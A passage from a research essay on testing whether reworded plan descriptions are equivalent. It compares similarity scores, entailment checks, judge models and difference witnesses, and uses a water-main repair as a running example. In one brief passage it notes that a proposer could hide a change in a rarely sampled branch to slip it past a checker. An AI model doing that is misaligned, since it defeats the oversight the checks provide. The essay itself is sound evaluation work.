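The "only if" version contains the original's words plus "only". The squares of the original's word counts add up to 79, and the extra word raises the sum to 80, so the similarity is 79 / √(79 × 80), or 0.99. The correct rewording scores lowest because it changes the most words, so any cutoff that accepts it also accepts the two wrong ones.

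Modern embeddings come from neural networks that take word order and context into account, but they can make the same mistake. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared correct answers to questions with versions in which only the key fact had changed, such as "Madrid" for "Paris". The average similarity over 1,000 pairs was 0.91. To fix this, they train an encoder that takes both the question and the answer as input to separate right answers from wrong ones. This suits a single factual question, but a plan description answers many questions at once, and the tester would have to know which of them the rewording might have got wrong.

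A cutoff also can't define an equivalence relation. Suppose the arrows for texts A, B and C lie in one plane, with B between A and C and 20 degrees from each. A and B have a similarity of 0.94, and so do B and C, but A and C have only 0.77. With a cutoff of 0.9, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. The score also can't show whether a rewording dropped a duty or added one, because it is the same whichever text comes first.

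### Entailment in both directions

A trained classifier can at least treat the two directions separately. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* describes the usual procedure (the 2024 paper applies it to a model's answers):

1. The program gives the classifier one text as the premise and the other as the hypothesis.
2. The classifier answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open.
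3. The program swaps the texts and asks again.
4. It accepts the pair only if both answers are "entailment".

For plans, "follows" has to mean that anyone who complies with the premise also complies with the hypothesis. Each answer is only a prediction of the label a human annotator would choose, so a "yes" in both directions does not prove equivalence as a two-way proof in mathematics would.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, use a strict form of this test, in which the classifier's score for entailment must exceed 0.75 in both directions. *RAmBLA* (2024), a framework for testing biomedical assistants, also lists a looser option that accepts entailment one way and neutral the other. A rule that accepts this combination as well as two-way entailment rejects a pair only if one direction is a contradiction or both are neutral. Here is what the two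 rules would do with a classifier that never made a mistake:

| Rewording | From the original to the rewording | From the rewording to the original | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered version | entailment | entailment | accepts | accepts |
| "And" version | entailment | neutral | rejects | accepts |
| "Only if" version | entailment | neutral | rejects | accepts |
| A version that drops the trucks and adds a duty to publish the test result | neutral | neutral | rejects | rejects |

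The rules give different results for the "and" version, which permits everything the original permits and more. The looser rule therefore accepts a different plan as equivalent, even though the classifier labelled both directions correctly.

The looser rule suits short factual answers better than plans. Hoche and colleagues found that classifiers gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The strict rule would reject many of these pairs even though both answers state the same fact. But extra words in a plan may add duties. Averaging the two scores, another option in *RAmBLA*, has a similar weakness. Scores of 0.98 and 0.56 average 0.77, which would pass a cutoff of 0.75 even though the score of 0.56 leaves one direction uncertain.

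Near misses tend to fall under "neutral". *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that this label covers unrelated texts, inferences that fail for pragmatic reasons, and hypotheses that are more specific than the premise. Annotators agree on it less than on the other two labels. Going from the "and" version back to the original is a case of a more specific hypothesis, because the original also specifies an order.

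Asking people whether two texts are paraphrases sets a lower standard than equivalence. In *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment in both directions in only 64% of the pairs they called paraphrases, in one direction in 28%, and in neither in 8%. A tester checking for equivalence should therefore ask about entailment in each direction, not whether the texts are paraphrases.

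### Judge models with written criteria

A judge model receives both texts and instructions for comparing them. Faghih and colleagues prompt the judge to decide whether a paraphrase has the same intent and meaning as the original question, without adding or removing constraints or changing the sentiment. The judge must also consider whether people could use the two interchangeably, then reply with a single "YES" or "NO".

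That is probably enough for a short question, which has few constraints to lose. For a plan, the word "constraints" covers the order of the steps, the conditions, the duties and the defaults, and a one-word reply doesn't show which of these the judge checked. Separate questions make the task clearer. These are the correct answers for the water-main plan, not the output of a model:

| Does the rewording keep... | Reordered version | "And" version | "Only if" version |
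|---|---|---|---|
| the same steps? | yes | yes | yes |
| the required order? | yes | no | yes |
| the crew's duty after a pass? | yes | yes | no |
| the crew's duty after any other result? | yes | yes | yes |

A "no" in one row also tells the tester where to look for a difference witness.

#### Requiring several judges to agree

Faghih and colleagues keep a paraphrase only if GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini both accept it and it passes the strict entailment test. Each added judge can only reduce the number of accepted pairs, whether or not they are equivalent. Suppose each of two judges accepts 20% of non-equivalent pairs and rejects 10% of equivalent ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false acceptances to 4% but raises false rejections to 19%. If both judges make mistakes on the same pairs, the second one helps much less.

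The team had people check 1,072 of the accepted pairs, and they agreed with the pipeline on 96.9 to 98.0%, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence about the finished set, but it doesn't show how well the judges detect a bad rewording. For example, assume the judges reject no good pairs. If 4 of every 100 candidates are bad and the judges catch two of them, about 98% of the accepted pairs are good. The result is the same if 40 of every 100 are bad and the judges catch 97% of those.

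To keep the paraphrases varied, the pipeline also discards any candidate that shares more than 80% of its words with the original. All three water-main rewordings exceed that limit, including the correct one. The filter removes many of the smallest near misses before a judge sees them, so the human check provides little evidence about cases such as a dropped "only" in an otherwise unchanged text.

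Agreement between judges can be just as hard to interpret. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) had a model turn multiple-choice answers into statements, then asked two judge models whether a sample of the statements kept the original meaning. The judges said yes for 99% of the sample and agreed with each other 98% of the time. Two judges that each said yes to 99% of the items at random would also agree about 98% of the time.

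### How accurate the judges are

Nobody seems to have published a test of judge models on human-labeled pairs of plan descriptions that differ by one small change. The critic that Rosa and colleagues audited in 24 cases did poorly, but it compared a text with a formal file. DeepSeek-V2.5, using a majority vote, accepted 25 of 130 non-equivalent pairs, but those were pairs of theorems.

On ordinary text, the methods agree with human labels about equally well. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) grouped answers to the same question by meaning and compared the groups with a human rater's, using the Fowlkes–Mallows index, which combines precision and recall over pairs of answers. For questions whose answers had more than one meaning, entailment judged by a language model scored 0.84, entailment judged by a trained classifier 0.84, and one method based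 on embeddings 0.87. These averages over ordinary answers don't show which method would detect a missing "then" in a plan description.

Larger tests exist for computer programs, because running two programs helps to settle whether they are equivalent. Like plans, programs have ordered steps and conditions. But programming languages are exact, so these tests leave out the ambiguity that causes much of the difficulty in comparing plan descriptions.

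*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, o3-mini, got 78.0% right, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models can do much better on simpler pairs. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) made one to five small changes to short Python programs, at most one of which affected what the program did. On 4,500 pairs, Qwen3-235B got 99.7% right and GPT-4.1-nano 55.5%. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) chained up to ten pairs of Java methods into two longer programs, which were equivalent unless one of the pairs differed.

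The models' errors are very uneven:

| Test | Model | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Other pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EquiBench*, programs for graphics processors | o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| *EquiBench*, assembly programs | o3-mini | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| *SCRBench* | GPT-4.1-nano | 11.6% | 99.3% |
| *CodeWalk*, ten chained pairs | GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3 | 46% and 51% | nearly all |

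These judges mostly err by rejecting equivalent programs, usually those with extensive changes. A tester who relied on them would be left with the easier pairs.

The high scores on non-equivalent pairs are also less reassuring than they look, because for graphics processors *EquiBench* took these pairs from different programs, not from slightly altered copies. To test altered copies, Li and colleagues started with an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly. They made two altered programs, each missing one command that makes each part of the program wait until the others have finished. The model called both equivalent to the original. Deleting such a command is like replacing "then" with "and" in a plan description. With a hint about the missing commands, the model judged both pairs correctly. Two cases can't establish an error rate, and the model dates from early 2025, but a certifier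 has to catch this kind of difference.

#### Length, prompt and order

Fang and colleagues measured the effect of length most directly:

| Chained pairs | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 73.3% |

Each of the first three lengths has about 80 items, so the small differences between two and three pairs mean little. The drop at ten is clear, and almost all of it comes from false rejections. A judge can reject a pair after finding one difference but must check every part to accept it correctly. The models gave their verdicts in a single call without running the code.

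Asking the model to reason before it answers can help a lot. In Saghatchian and colleagues' tests on *SCRBench*, it raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 88.0% to 99.6%. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 98.3% for one change to 79.3% for five, but with reasoning it was still 99.3% for five. On *EquiBench*, the same kind of instruction changed four models' scores by at most 2.5 points, usually lowering them. The *SCRBench* changes are small and local, so a line-by-line comparison can find them, while many *EquiBench* pairs differ in their whole structure. A rewording that moves clauses around is probably somewhere in between.

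Worked examples in the prompt can bias the verdict. The single example in *SCRBench* had the answer "no". GPT-4.1-nano recognised 11.6% of the equivalent pairs with the example and 31.2% without it. For plans, it would be sensible to include examples of both answers and test whether they help.

None of the main experiments in these three benchmarks swaps the two programs to see whether the verdict changes, though this check takes little effort. Equivalence doesn't depend on the order of the texts, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

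### The circularity objection

A judge model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the rewording. A model that reads "and" as "and then" may replace one with the other and later judge the two texts equivalent. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and then judged them. Faghih and colleagues later used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges instead, but all three models come from OpenAI. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini were also among the models the study tested for consistency.

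These overlaps can distort a test in opposite directions. If the judge misses the same differences as the writer, it accepts a pair that isn't equivalent, and an approver that detects the difference looks inconsistent. If the judge and the approver miss the same differences, the approver looks better than it is.

A judge that resembles the approver can also remove the approver's failures from the test. Suppose an approver changes its verdict on 20 of 100 equivalent pairs because it sees differences that aren't there. A judge built on the same model rejects 15 of those 20 pairs for the same reason, along with 5 of the other 80. The approver then changes its verdict on 5 of the remaining 80 pairs, so the tester reports a rate of about 6% instead of 20%. (The numbers are invented, but any judge that is confused by the same texts as the approver will push the result this way.)

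#### Judges from other model families

The easiest response is to use judges from companies that made neither the writer nor the approver. This should help with the quirks of a particular model, but nobody seems to have measured how often judges from different families accept the same bad rewording. GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3 come from different companies, yet on ten chained pairs their scores were within a point of each other, and both wrongly rejected about half of the equivalent programs. These averages don't show whether both models got the same pairs wrong. In the MathCheck audit by Thomas and Thomas, all the models took "four times more than" to mean "four times", as most people do. Models trained on similar English will probably learn some of the same misreadings.

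An entailment classifier may share fewer errors with a chat model than a second chat model would, because it is a more different kind of judge. But it may wrongly reject a long rewording of a short text.

#### Human labels

People can check a pair without relying on any model, but they also read "and" as "and then". Their labels also depend on the question they are asked, as the gap between paraphrase and two-way entailment shows. In Faghih and colleagues' check, only one of the five annotators judged each pair, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, three annotators approved the doubtful rewrite of the privacy rule. Human labels are most useful for measuring how often a judge errs, for instance on pairs with planted changes, but the annotators need the same detailed questions as the judge.

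#### Asking for a difference witness

The most promising reply is to stop asking the judge for a bare verdict:

1. The tester asks the judge for one course of events that complies with one description and violates the other.
2. A checker who sees only the first description decides whether those events comply with it.
3. Another checker does the same with only the second description.
4. If the answers differ, the tester rejects the pair and records the events as the reason.

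For the "and" version, the judge might propose that the crew shuts the valve at 8:00 and sends the notices at 8:30. The first checker finds that this violates the original, and the second finds that it complies with the rewording. Neither checker has to compare two long texts or rely on the judge's verdict.

This procedure works well against judges that reject too often, because a judge that answers "different" by default can't produce a witness that passes both checks. It also exposes correct verdicts that lack a good reason. In *SCRBench*, Mistral-Small-24B gave the right verdict on 94.7% of pairs, but when told that a pair differed, it picked the responsible change from a list of nine only 54.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right change 97.1% of the time, so some models can usually find the reason. Inventing a scenario is a different task from picking from a list, though, and no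 comparable figure exists for plans. For programs, Saghatchian and colleagues cite Allamanis and Yin (2025), who have language models search for counterexamples and use feedback from running the code.

Failing to find a witness proves much less than finding one. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) gives two reasons for programs: no algorithm can decide whether every pair of programs is equivalent, and no finite number of trials can cover infinitely many inputs. The paper therefore uses agreement on a random sample of inputs instead. A simple plan may have few enough cases to list them all, but a random sample can still miss a case where the descriptions differ. If two descriptions differ only when the laboratory returns an inconclusive result, and this happens once in 200 tests, 100 random scenarios will miss the difference about 61% of the time.

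A misreading can also keep the search from finding the scenario that would expose it. A judge that reads "and" as "and then" is unlikely to generate a scenario in which the crew shuts the valve first. The tester can reduce this risk by using a program to generate scenarios that reverse each pair of steps, cover every possible test result, including an inconclusive one, and leave out each duty in turn. The judge then only has to check whether each scenario complies with each description, one description at a time. It may still misread both descriptions in the same way, so a person should read at least the scenarios that would do the most harm.

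## Why long and consequential plans are harder to certify

The water-main repair has four steps and one test, so a person can read every scenario in which two descriptions of it might differ. A plan to replace the mains of a whole district might have 200 steps, exceptions that each cover several steps, and instructions for emergencies that may never happen. Every check described so far becomes less reliable on such a plan, for several unrelated reasons.

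### Small errors add up

Suppose rewording a step has a 1% chance of changing its meaning in a way the checker misses, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a plan of *n* reworded steps contains at least one such error is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps | Chance of at least one missed change | Rate per step that would keep the whole plan at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |
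| 200 | 86.6% | 0.005% |

A rate of 0.005% means one missed change in 20,000 steps. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a tester would have to examine about 60,000 reworded steps and find no missed changes. By comparison, Faghih and colleagues had people check 1,072 pairs.

Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic, because real errors cluster. Suppose a model misreads "and" in 5% of plans and gets a fifth of the steps wrong in each of those. The average is still 1% per step, but only about 5% of the 200-step plans contain a missed change. A tester therefore can't work out the error rate for long plans from the rate for single steps, and has to measure it on long plans.

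False rejections accumulate too. A checker that wrongly rejects 3% of equivalent steps and requires every step to pass will reject 26% of equivalent ten-step plans and 99.8% of equivalent 200-step plans. Most of the errors that Fang and colleagues found in their chained programs were false rejections.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. They paired each editing task with its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into files by type of expense and then merging the files again. A perfect model would return the original document. After each round trip, a program parsed the result into its parts (for a recipe, the ingredients, steps and tips) and scored its similarity to the original, with 100 for a perfect match. These are the three best of the 19 models they tested:

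| Model | After one round trip | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

The damage grew more slowly than simple compounding would predict. If every round trip had done as much harm as the first, Opus would have ended at 55. The tasks were also more demanding than paraphrasing, and newer models may do better. Still, a tester who uses a series of model edits to produce a distant rewording should compare the last text with the first, because the model may have changed clauses it wasn't asked to change. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as "sparse but severe", and sparse errors are easy to miss when skimming. A GPT 5.4 judge was a poor substitute for the parser. Like the other general-purpose similarity measures, it explained at most a quarter of the variation in the parsed scores.

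### What models miss in long documents

Dropped content is especially hard for judge models to notice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* using 500 pairs of medical notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing a single error. Judge models scored each note, given the consultation transcript. A judge succeeded if it scored the faulty copy lower, so guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight ways of prompting the judge, the success rate was 79 to 94% when the error added or altered content, and 50 to 63% when it removed a fact.

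The team suggests that when a fact is missing, a judge has no text to identify as the error. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the correct notes. The eight original judges could not reason before answering, which probably made them less accurate. The team repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model and found the same gap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5.1 as a reviewer of answer keys. GPT-5.1's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 28 points for wrongly included answers but by only 4 points for missing ones.

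For plans, this means that a judge may miss a duty that one description omits. But comparing two plan descriptions has an advantage over checking a medical note. A note may properly leave things out, whereas equivalent plans have to match in both directions, so anything missing from one text is an addition in the other. The tester can ask the judge what the second text adds to the first, then swap the texts and ask again, so that the judge only looks for additions. Results from AbsenceBench, an earlier benchmark that Fox and colleagues summarise, suggest this is worth trying. With both documents in view, models found insertions with an F1 of 86 to 99.5%, depending on the type of text, and did far worse on deletions. The swap requires one extra call and still needs testing on plans.

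An omission can be hard to notice when the text still mentions the missing information elsewhere. When a second statement of the missing fact remained in the note, the best of the eight designs succeeded only 52.6% of the time. Similarly, a rewording of the water-main plan could delete "Notify the 600 households" but keep a later phrase about "the households already notified", and someone reading quickly will assume the instruction is still there.

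Real documents also seem to be much harder than artificial ones. For *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) collected 224 Swiss government web pages in English, German, French and Italian, and had people mark every word whose meaning differed between versions. The pages averaged only about 400 words. On an artificial English–German test made of short joined sentences, GPT-4o's marks correlated at 0.43 with the human ones. On the real English–German pages, the correlation was 0.04, while two human annotators reached 0.56 with each other. The models often missed differences near the end of a document. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the texts were in different languages, and marking individual words is stricter than judging a pair as a whole, so current models should do better on two English plans. But the gap is a reason not to trust scores from artificial pairs.

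### When equivalent steps make different plans

A reworded plan can differ from the original even if each of its steps is equivalent to its counterpart and the checker makes no mistakes.

Replacing part of a plan with another version keeps the whole plan equivalent if three conditions hold. Both versions must permit the same courses of action, or runs, from every starting situation, including unlikely ones. Anything else that can happen in the middle of one version must also be able to happen in the middle of the other. And the rest of the plan must depend on the part only through what the crew does, not through its number, position, length or wording. The runs of "A, then B" are the runs of A, each continued by a run of B. The runs of "if *p*, do A; otherwise do B" are the runs of A when *p* is true and those of B when it isn't. Replacing A with something that has the same runs changes neither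 set, however deeply A is nested in the plan.

Here is a plan that breaks the last condition:

> Step 4: Shut valve A. Step 5: Replace the pipe. If any step takes more than two hours, call the supervisor.

> Step 4: Shut valve A, then replace the pipe. If any step takes more than two hours, call the supervisor.

The crew does the same work in the same order, and the last sentence hasn't changed. But suppose the valve is stiff and takes 30 minutes, and the pipe takes an hour and 45 minutes. In the original, no step exceeds two hours. In the rewording, step 4 takes two hours and 15 minutes, so the crew must call the supervisor. The word "any" ranges over the steps, and the rewording changed what counts as a step.

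An exception can likewise affect distant sections of a plan. Suppose sections 2 and 3 both list checks to make before the shut-off, in any order, and section 9 adds that "in an emergency, the crew may skip section 2". A rewording moves "Check that the hospital's reserve tank is full" from section 3 to section 2. The sentence is unchanged, and on an ordinary day the crew makes the same checks. In an emergency, however, the crew may now skip this check and cut off a hospital whose tank is empty.

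Two edits that are each harmless can also cause harm when combined. If section 2 tells the crew to notify the households before shutting any valve, and section 7 forbids shutting a valve until the households have been notified, deleting either sentence leaves the plan's meaning unchanged, but deleting both removes the safeguard. A checker that compares each edit separately with the original will accept both, so it also has to compare the finished text with the original. Working documents do contain this kind of repetition. Fox and colleagues found that 51.6% of the critical facts a medical scribe might plausibly get wrong appeared in more than one place in the note.

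Such connections are hard to find in a long text. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for conflicting rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. This task differs from comparing two texts, but both require reading scattered clauses together. The document contains 405 rules, which make 81,810 pairs. One conflict is between a rule against changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask to change and a rule that code should run. If a user supplies broken code and asks only for added comments, the model can't satisfy both.

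The team gave Claude Opus 5 the task in several forms. In some, it had to support each report with a witness (a concrete situation where both rules apply but can't both be followed) and explain why no exception resolved the conflict.

| What the model received | Conflicts reported | Confirmed by two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document, as an agent | 9 | 0 |
| The whole document, in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
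| Rules grouped by section, witness required | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic, no witness required | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by topic, witness required | 13 | 5 |

When the model had the whole document, it often reported a conflict that a nearby exception had already resolved. Grouping the rules by section separated related ones. The last method did best, but eight of its 13 reports were wrong, and the number of conflicts it missed is unknown.

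One of the five confirmed conflicts also looks doubtful. In it, a mother who has described putting her child at risk asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mother. One rule says the model "may" follow norms of politeness, and another forbids flattery. A model that declines to reassure her complies with both, so the pair doesn't meet the paper's definition of a conflict, which requires that no behaviour can satisfy both rules. If the reviewers treated a permission as a duty, they made the same kind of mistake as someone who paraphrases "must" as "can".

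Other long documents have the same structure. *Policy Central* (2026) notes that some American police departments spread their rules on the use of force across several sections. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark on contracts, includes cases in which deleting words from one section makes it contradict another. In a test on ten privacy policies, *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found that each genuine contradiction was missed by at least one combination of model and prompt. If one model checks a long text once and reports no contradictions, that is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

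### The number of cases and the cost of comparing them

Each yes/no condition doubles the number of cases in which two plans might differ, so 20 conditions give 1,048,576 cases. A person checking one case a minute without stopping would need about two years, although a computer could check them all in seconds. With 60 conditions, a computer checking a million cases per second would need about 36,500 years. But if each of 20 conditions governs only its own step, 40 cases are enough.

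Whether a general method can avoid listing the cases depends on the kind of plan. This result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input.

Two conditions built from "and", "or" and "not" are equivalent unless some combination of facts makes one true and the other false. That combination is a difference witness, and it is quick to check. Equivalence therefore belongs to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has evidence that is short and quick to check. NP is the matching class for "yes" answers. Equivalence is also coNP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in coNP. This follows from Stephen Cook's 1971 proof that satisfiability, the question of whether any combination of facts makes a condition true, is NP-complete. A condition is unsatisfiable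 exactly when it is equivalent to "false", so a fast test of equivalence would also settle satisfiability. Nobody has found such a test, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Plans that say what must happen "until" or "after" something else need a language such as linear temporal logic (LTL), where searching for a run that separates two formulas is again a satisfiability problem. *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (Bauland, Schneider and colleagues, 2008) credits Sistla and Clarke (1985) with the basic result that satisfiability is either NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which temporal operators the language allows. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With all the standard operators, LTL equivalence is PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of Clausal Fragments of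 LTL* (2013) reports that satisfiability is NP-complete with only "always" and "eventually", so equivalence is coNP-complete in that case. In the full language, even a difference witness can be impractically long, because a short set of formulas can describe a counter that runs through an exponential number of values before anything differs.

Other descriptions give a goal and some rules but no steps, such as "restore safe water to the 600 households without breaking company policy". In STRIPS, the basic fragment of PDDL, *n* facts allow 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan can pass through an exponential number of them. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. His limited-memory procedure tries each state as a possible halfway point and then treats each half the same way, so it stores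 only a short chain of halfway points. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1*, say that the exact complexity is still open when the limit is one of each.

A general test of equivalence would have to solve plan existence, the problem of deciding whether a task has any valid plan. For any task, we can write a second one with the same starting facts and rules but an impossible goal. The second task has no valid plans, so the two tasks have the same valid plans exactly when the first has none either.

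Finally, no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary computer programs are equivalent. Suppose one program prints "done" immediately, and another runs some program P before printing "done". They behave alike exactly when P eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine that. The same limit applies to an AI agent's plan if the plan is a script that can repeat steps and store unlimited data. It does not apply to a repair plan that includes the instruction "repeat until the water is clean" if the plan's model has a fixed set of facts. Planning with variables is also undecidable in general, but Bylander cites a proof that this happens only with infinitely many objects, so a plan for 600 households is unaffected.

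| Kind of plan | What the checker compares | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Named steps with ordering constraints, no branches | permitted sequences | easy, by comparing transitive closures |
| One decision that depends on a combination of facts | the action taken in every case | coNP-complete |
| Standing rules with "until" and "after" | permitted runs | PSPACE-complete |
| Goal and rules without steps | valid plans | at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE |
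| Script with loops and unlimited storage | behaviour | undecidable |

These are worst-case results. No known fast method (or, in the last row, no method at all) works for every pair, but particular pairs may be easy. Chip designers routinely prove the equivalence of circuits with far more than 20 inputs. Bylander found a fast method for planning problems in which every action has a single effect and no precondition requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified Blocks World fits this description, since a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up.

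The form of a plan can also make the comparison easy. Suppose both plans are trees that ask one yes/no question at each fork. The checker compares every path through the first tree with every path through the second. If two paths don't give opposite answers to any question, they must end in the same action for the plans to be equivalent. Two trees with 50 paths each need only 2,500 such comparisons, however many conditions they involve. But a short combination of conditions can become an enormous tree.

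Published tests have stayed far below these limits. The classical problems for which Rosa and colleagues had a semantic check averaged 8.2 objects, 13 initial facts and 4.8 goal facts, and the largest had 19 objects. A model of the water-main repair that treats each household separately would have more than 30 times that number of objects. High scores on small problems don't show how translation or comparison would perform on a plan for a district.

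### Terms that depend on a later judgement

An instruction like "Pump out the trench if necessary" has no fixed condition for a program to compare, because someone at the site will decide later what is necessary. Long plans tend to contain more phrases like this because their writers can't foresee every situation months ahead.

| Rewording | Is it equivalent? |
|---|---|
| "Pump out the trench if the foreman considers it necessary" | Only if the foreman was going to decide anyway |
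| "Pump out the trench if it holds more than 10 cm of water" | No; 5 cm around a live cable may make pumping necessary |
| "Pump out the trench as needed" | Yes, if the same person would apply the same standard |

A checker can treat "necessary" as an undefined condition and require the two plans to agree whatever it means. This works well when the word appears in both texts and only the surrounding words change. But the checker must not assume that a word has the same meaning everywhere. "Give the households reasonable notice. Give the hospital reasonable notice" probably means a day for the households and a week for the hospital. If the translation uses one symbol for both, the checker will certify the rewording "Give the households and the hospital the same reasonable notice", which could give the hospital only a day's notice.

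Xie and colleagues kept their rules in ordinary language partly for this reason. They argue that formal languages lose defaults, soft obligations and the differences between "may", "must" and "should". Leaving the terms in English avoids that loss, but a language model then has to interpret them, so the comparison is no longer exact. Replacing an open term with a figure makes the comparison exact but changes the plan, because it takes a decision away from the person on the spot. For a test of rewordings, it is usually better to keep each open term in the same words in both texts and to state who decides.

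### Rare branches can hold most of the harm

A short plan can also be hard to certify if the difference between the two versions matters only in an unlikely situation. For example, moving the hospital check to section 2 matters only in an emergency. If emergencies occur in 0.1% of runs, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 random scenarios will include none. A tester would need about 3,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

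The harm values in this example are invented. In 5% of runs, the water fails its test and the households spend a night without tap water, which counts as one unit of harm. In the 0.1% with an emergency, the crew cuts off water to a hospital whose tank is empty, which counts as 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.05 units from failed tests and 1 unit from emergencies, so the rare emergency branch accounts for about 95% of the total. A checker could report that the two descriptions agreed in all 1,000 trials and still have missed most of the expected harm, which an approver should care about.

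Careful approvers pay special attention to such branches. An approver who accepts the original plan but rejects the rewording because of the hospital has made a good decision, but a tester who relied on random scenarios would wrongly attribute it to the wording. The calculation also assumes that the difference was introduced by accident. A proposer who wanted to slip a change past a checker would put it in a branch that random scenarios seldom reach.

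### Remedies and what they cost

Dividing a plan with 20 conditions into four modules of five reduces the number of cases from 1,048,576 to 4 × 32 = 128. This is safe if each module depends on the others only through a stated list of facts, and if rules that apply across modules, such as the emergency exception, are worded identically in both texts. The Model Spec results suggest dividing the plan by topic, since grouping by topic found five conflicts and grouping by section found one. Modules don't stop errors from accumulating, because the plan still has 200 steps. They also exclude rewordings that move an exception from one part of the plan to another, which are often a harder test for an approver than new synonyms.

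Directed search is the best way to test rare branches. A program that makes every condition named in either text true in some scenarios and false in others reaches the emergency at once, however unlikely it is. It can also cover every pair of conditions. Twenty yes/no conditions form 190 pairs, each with four possible combinations of answers, and eight well-chosen scenarios cover all 760 combinations. The search can still miss a difference that depends on three particular answers, or on a circumstance neither text names, such as an inconclusive laboratory result. On the Model Spec, requiring a witness cut the reports from 221 to 13 and raised the number confirmed from three to five, but people still had to check each report.

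The tester could also certify only the clauses that matter to the decision. If 12 of the 200 clauses matter, and each has a 0.1% chance of a missed change, the risk of missing a change in any certified clause falls from 18% to about 1.2%. Concentrating on serious losses also makes them somewhat easier to find. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, found that the medical prompt that flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission caught 58.9% of the omissions graded critical. But someone has to decide what is critical. Without written criteria, two models that graded the same medical details agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66.

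An invariance test makes that choice even harder because the tester often doesn't know what the approver's decision depends on. A clause that looks irrelevant can also control a relevant one, as the emergency exception controls the hospital check. The selection therefore has to include every clause that can switch an important clause on or off, change its order, or alter what its words refer to.

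The tester can avoid much of this by rewording only the 12 selected clauses and leaving the other 188 unchanged. Unchanged text can't contain a new paraphrasing error, so the checker can concentrate on the 12 reworded clauses and their connections to the rest. However, this test only shows how the approver responds to a different wording of those 12 clauses, and the tester may have wanted to know more about the 200-step plan.

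## What a certificate can state, and with what error rate

A test that rewords only 12 clauses of a long plan can still be useful if readers of the result know that the rest of the plan stayed the same. The certificate records such facts.

*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that output a witness with each answer, so that a user can check the witness instead of trusting the program. When a check rejects a pair of plan descriptions, a difference witness serves this purpose. *Counterexample-Carrying FormalRx* similarly proposes that anyone who reports a mistranslation of mathematics into Lean must supply a small artefact, which Lean can check, that distinguishes the translation from the intended statement. An accepted pair has no equally short witness, so its certificate must list everything the acceptance depends on.

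### A certificate for the reordered version

Here is a certificate for the original water-main plan and the reordered version. The error rate is invented for illustration, and the other entries follow from the two texts.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Texts | The full wording of both descriptions, as the approver will see them |
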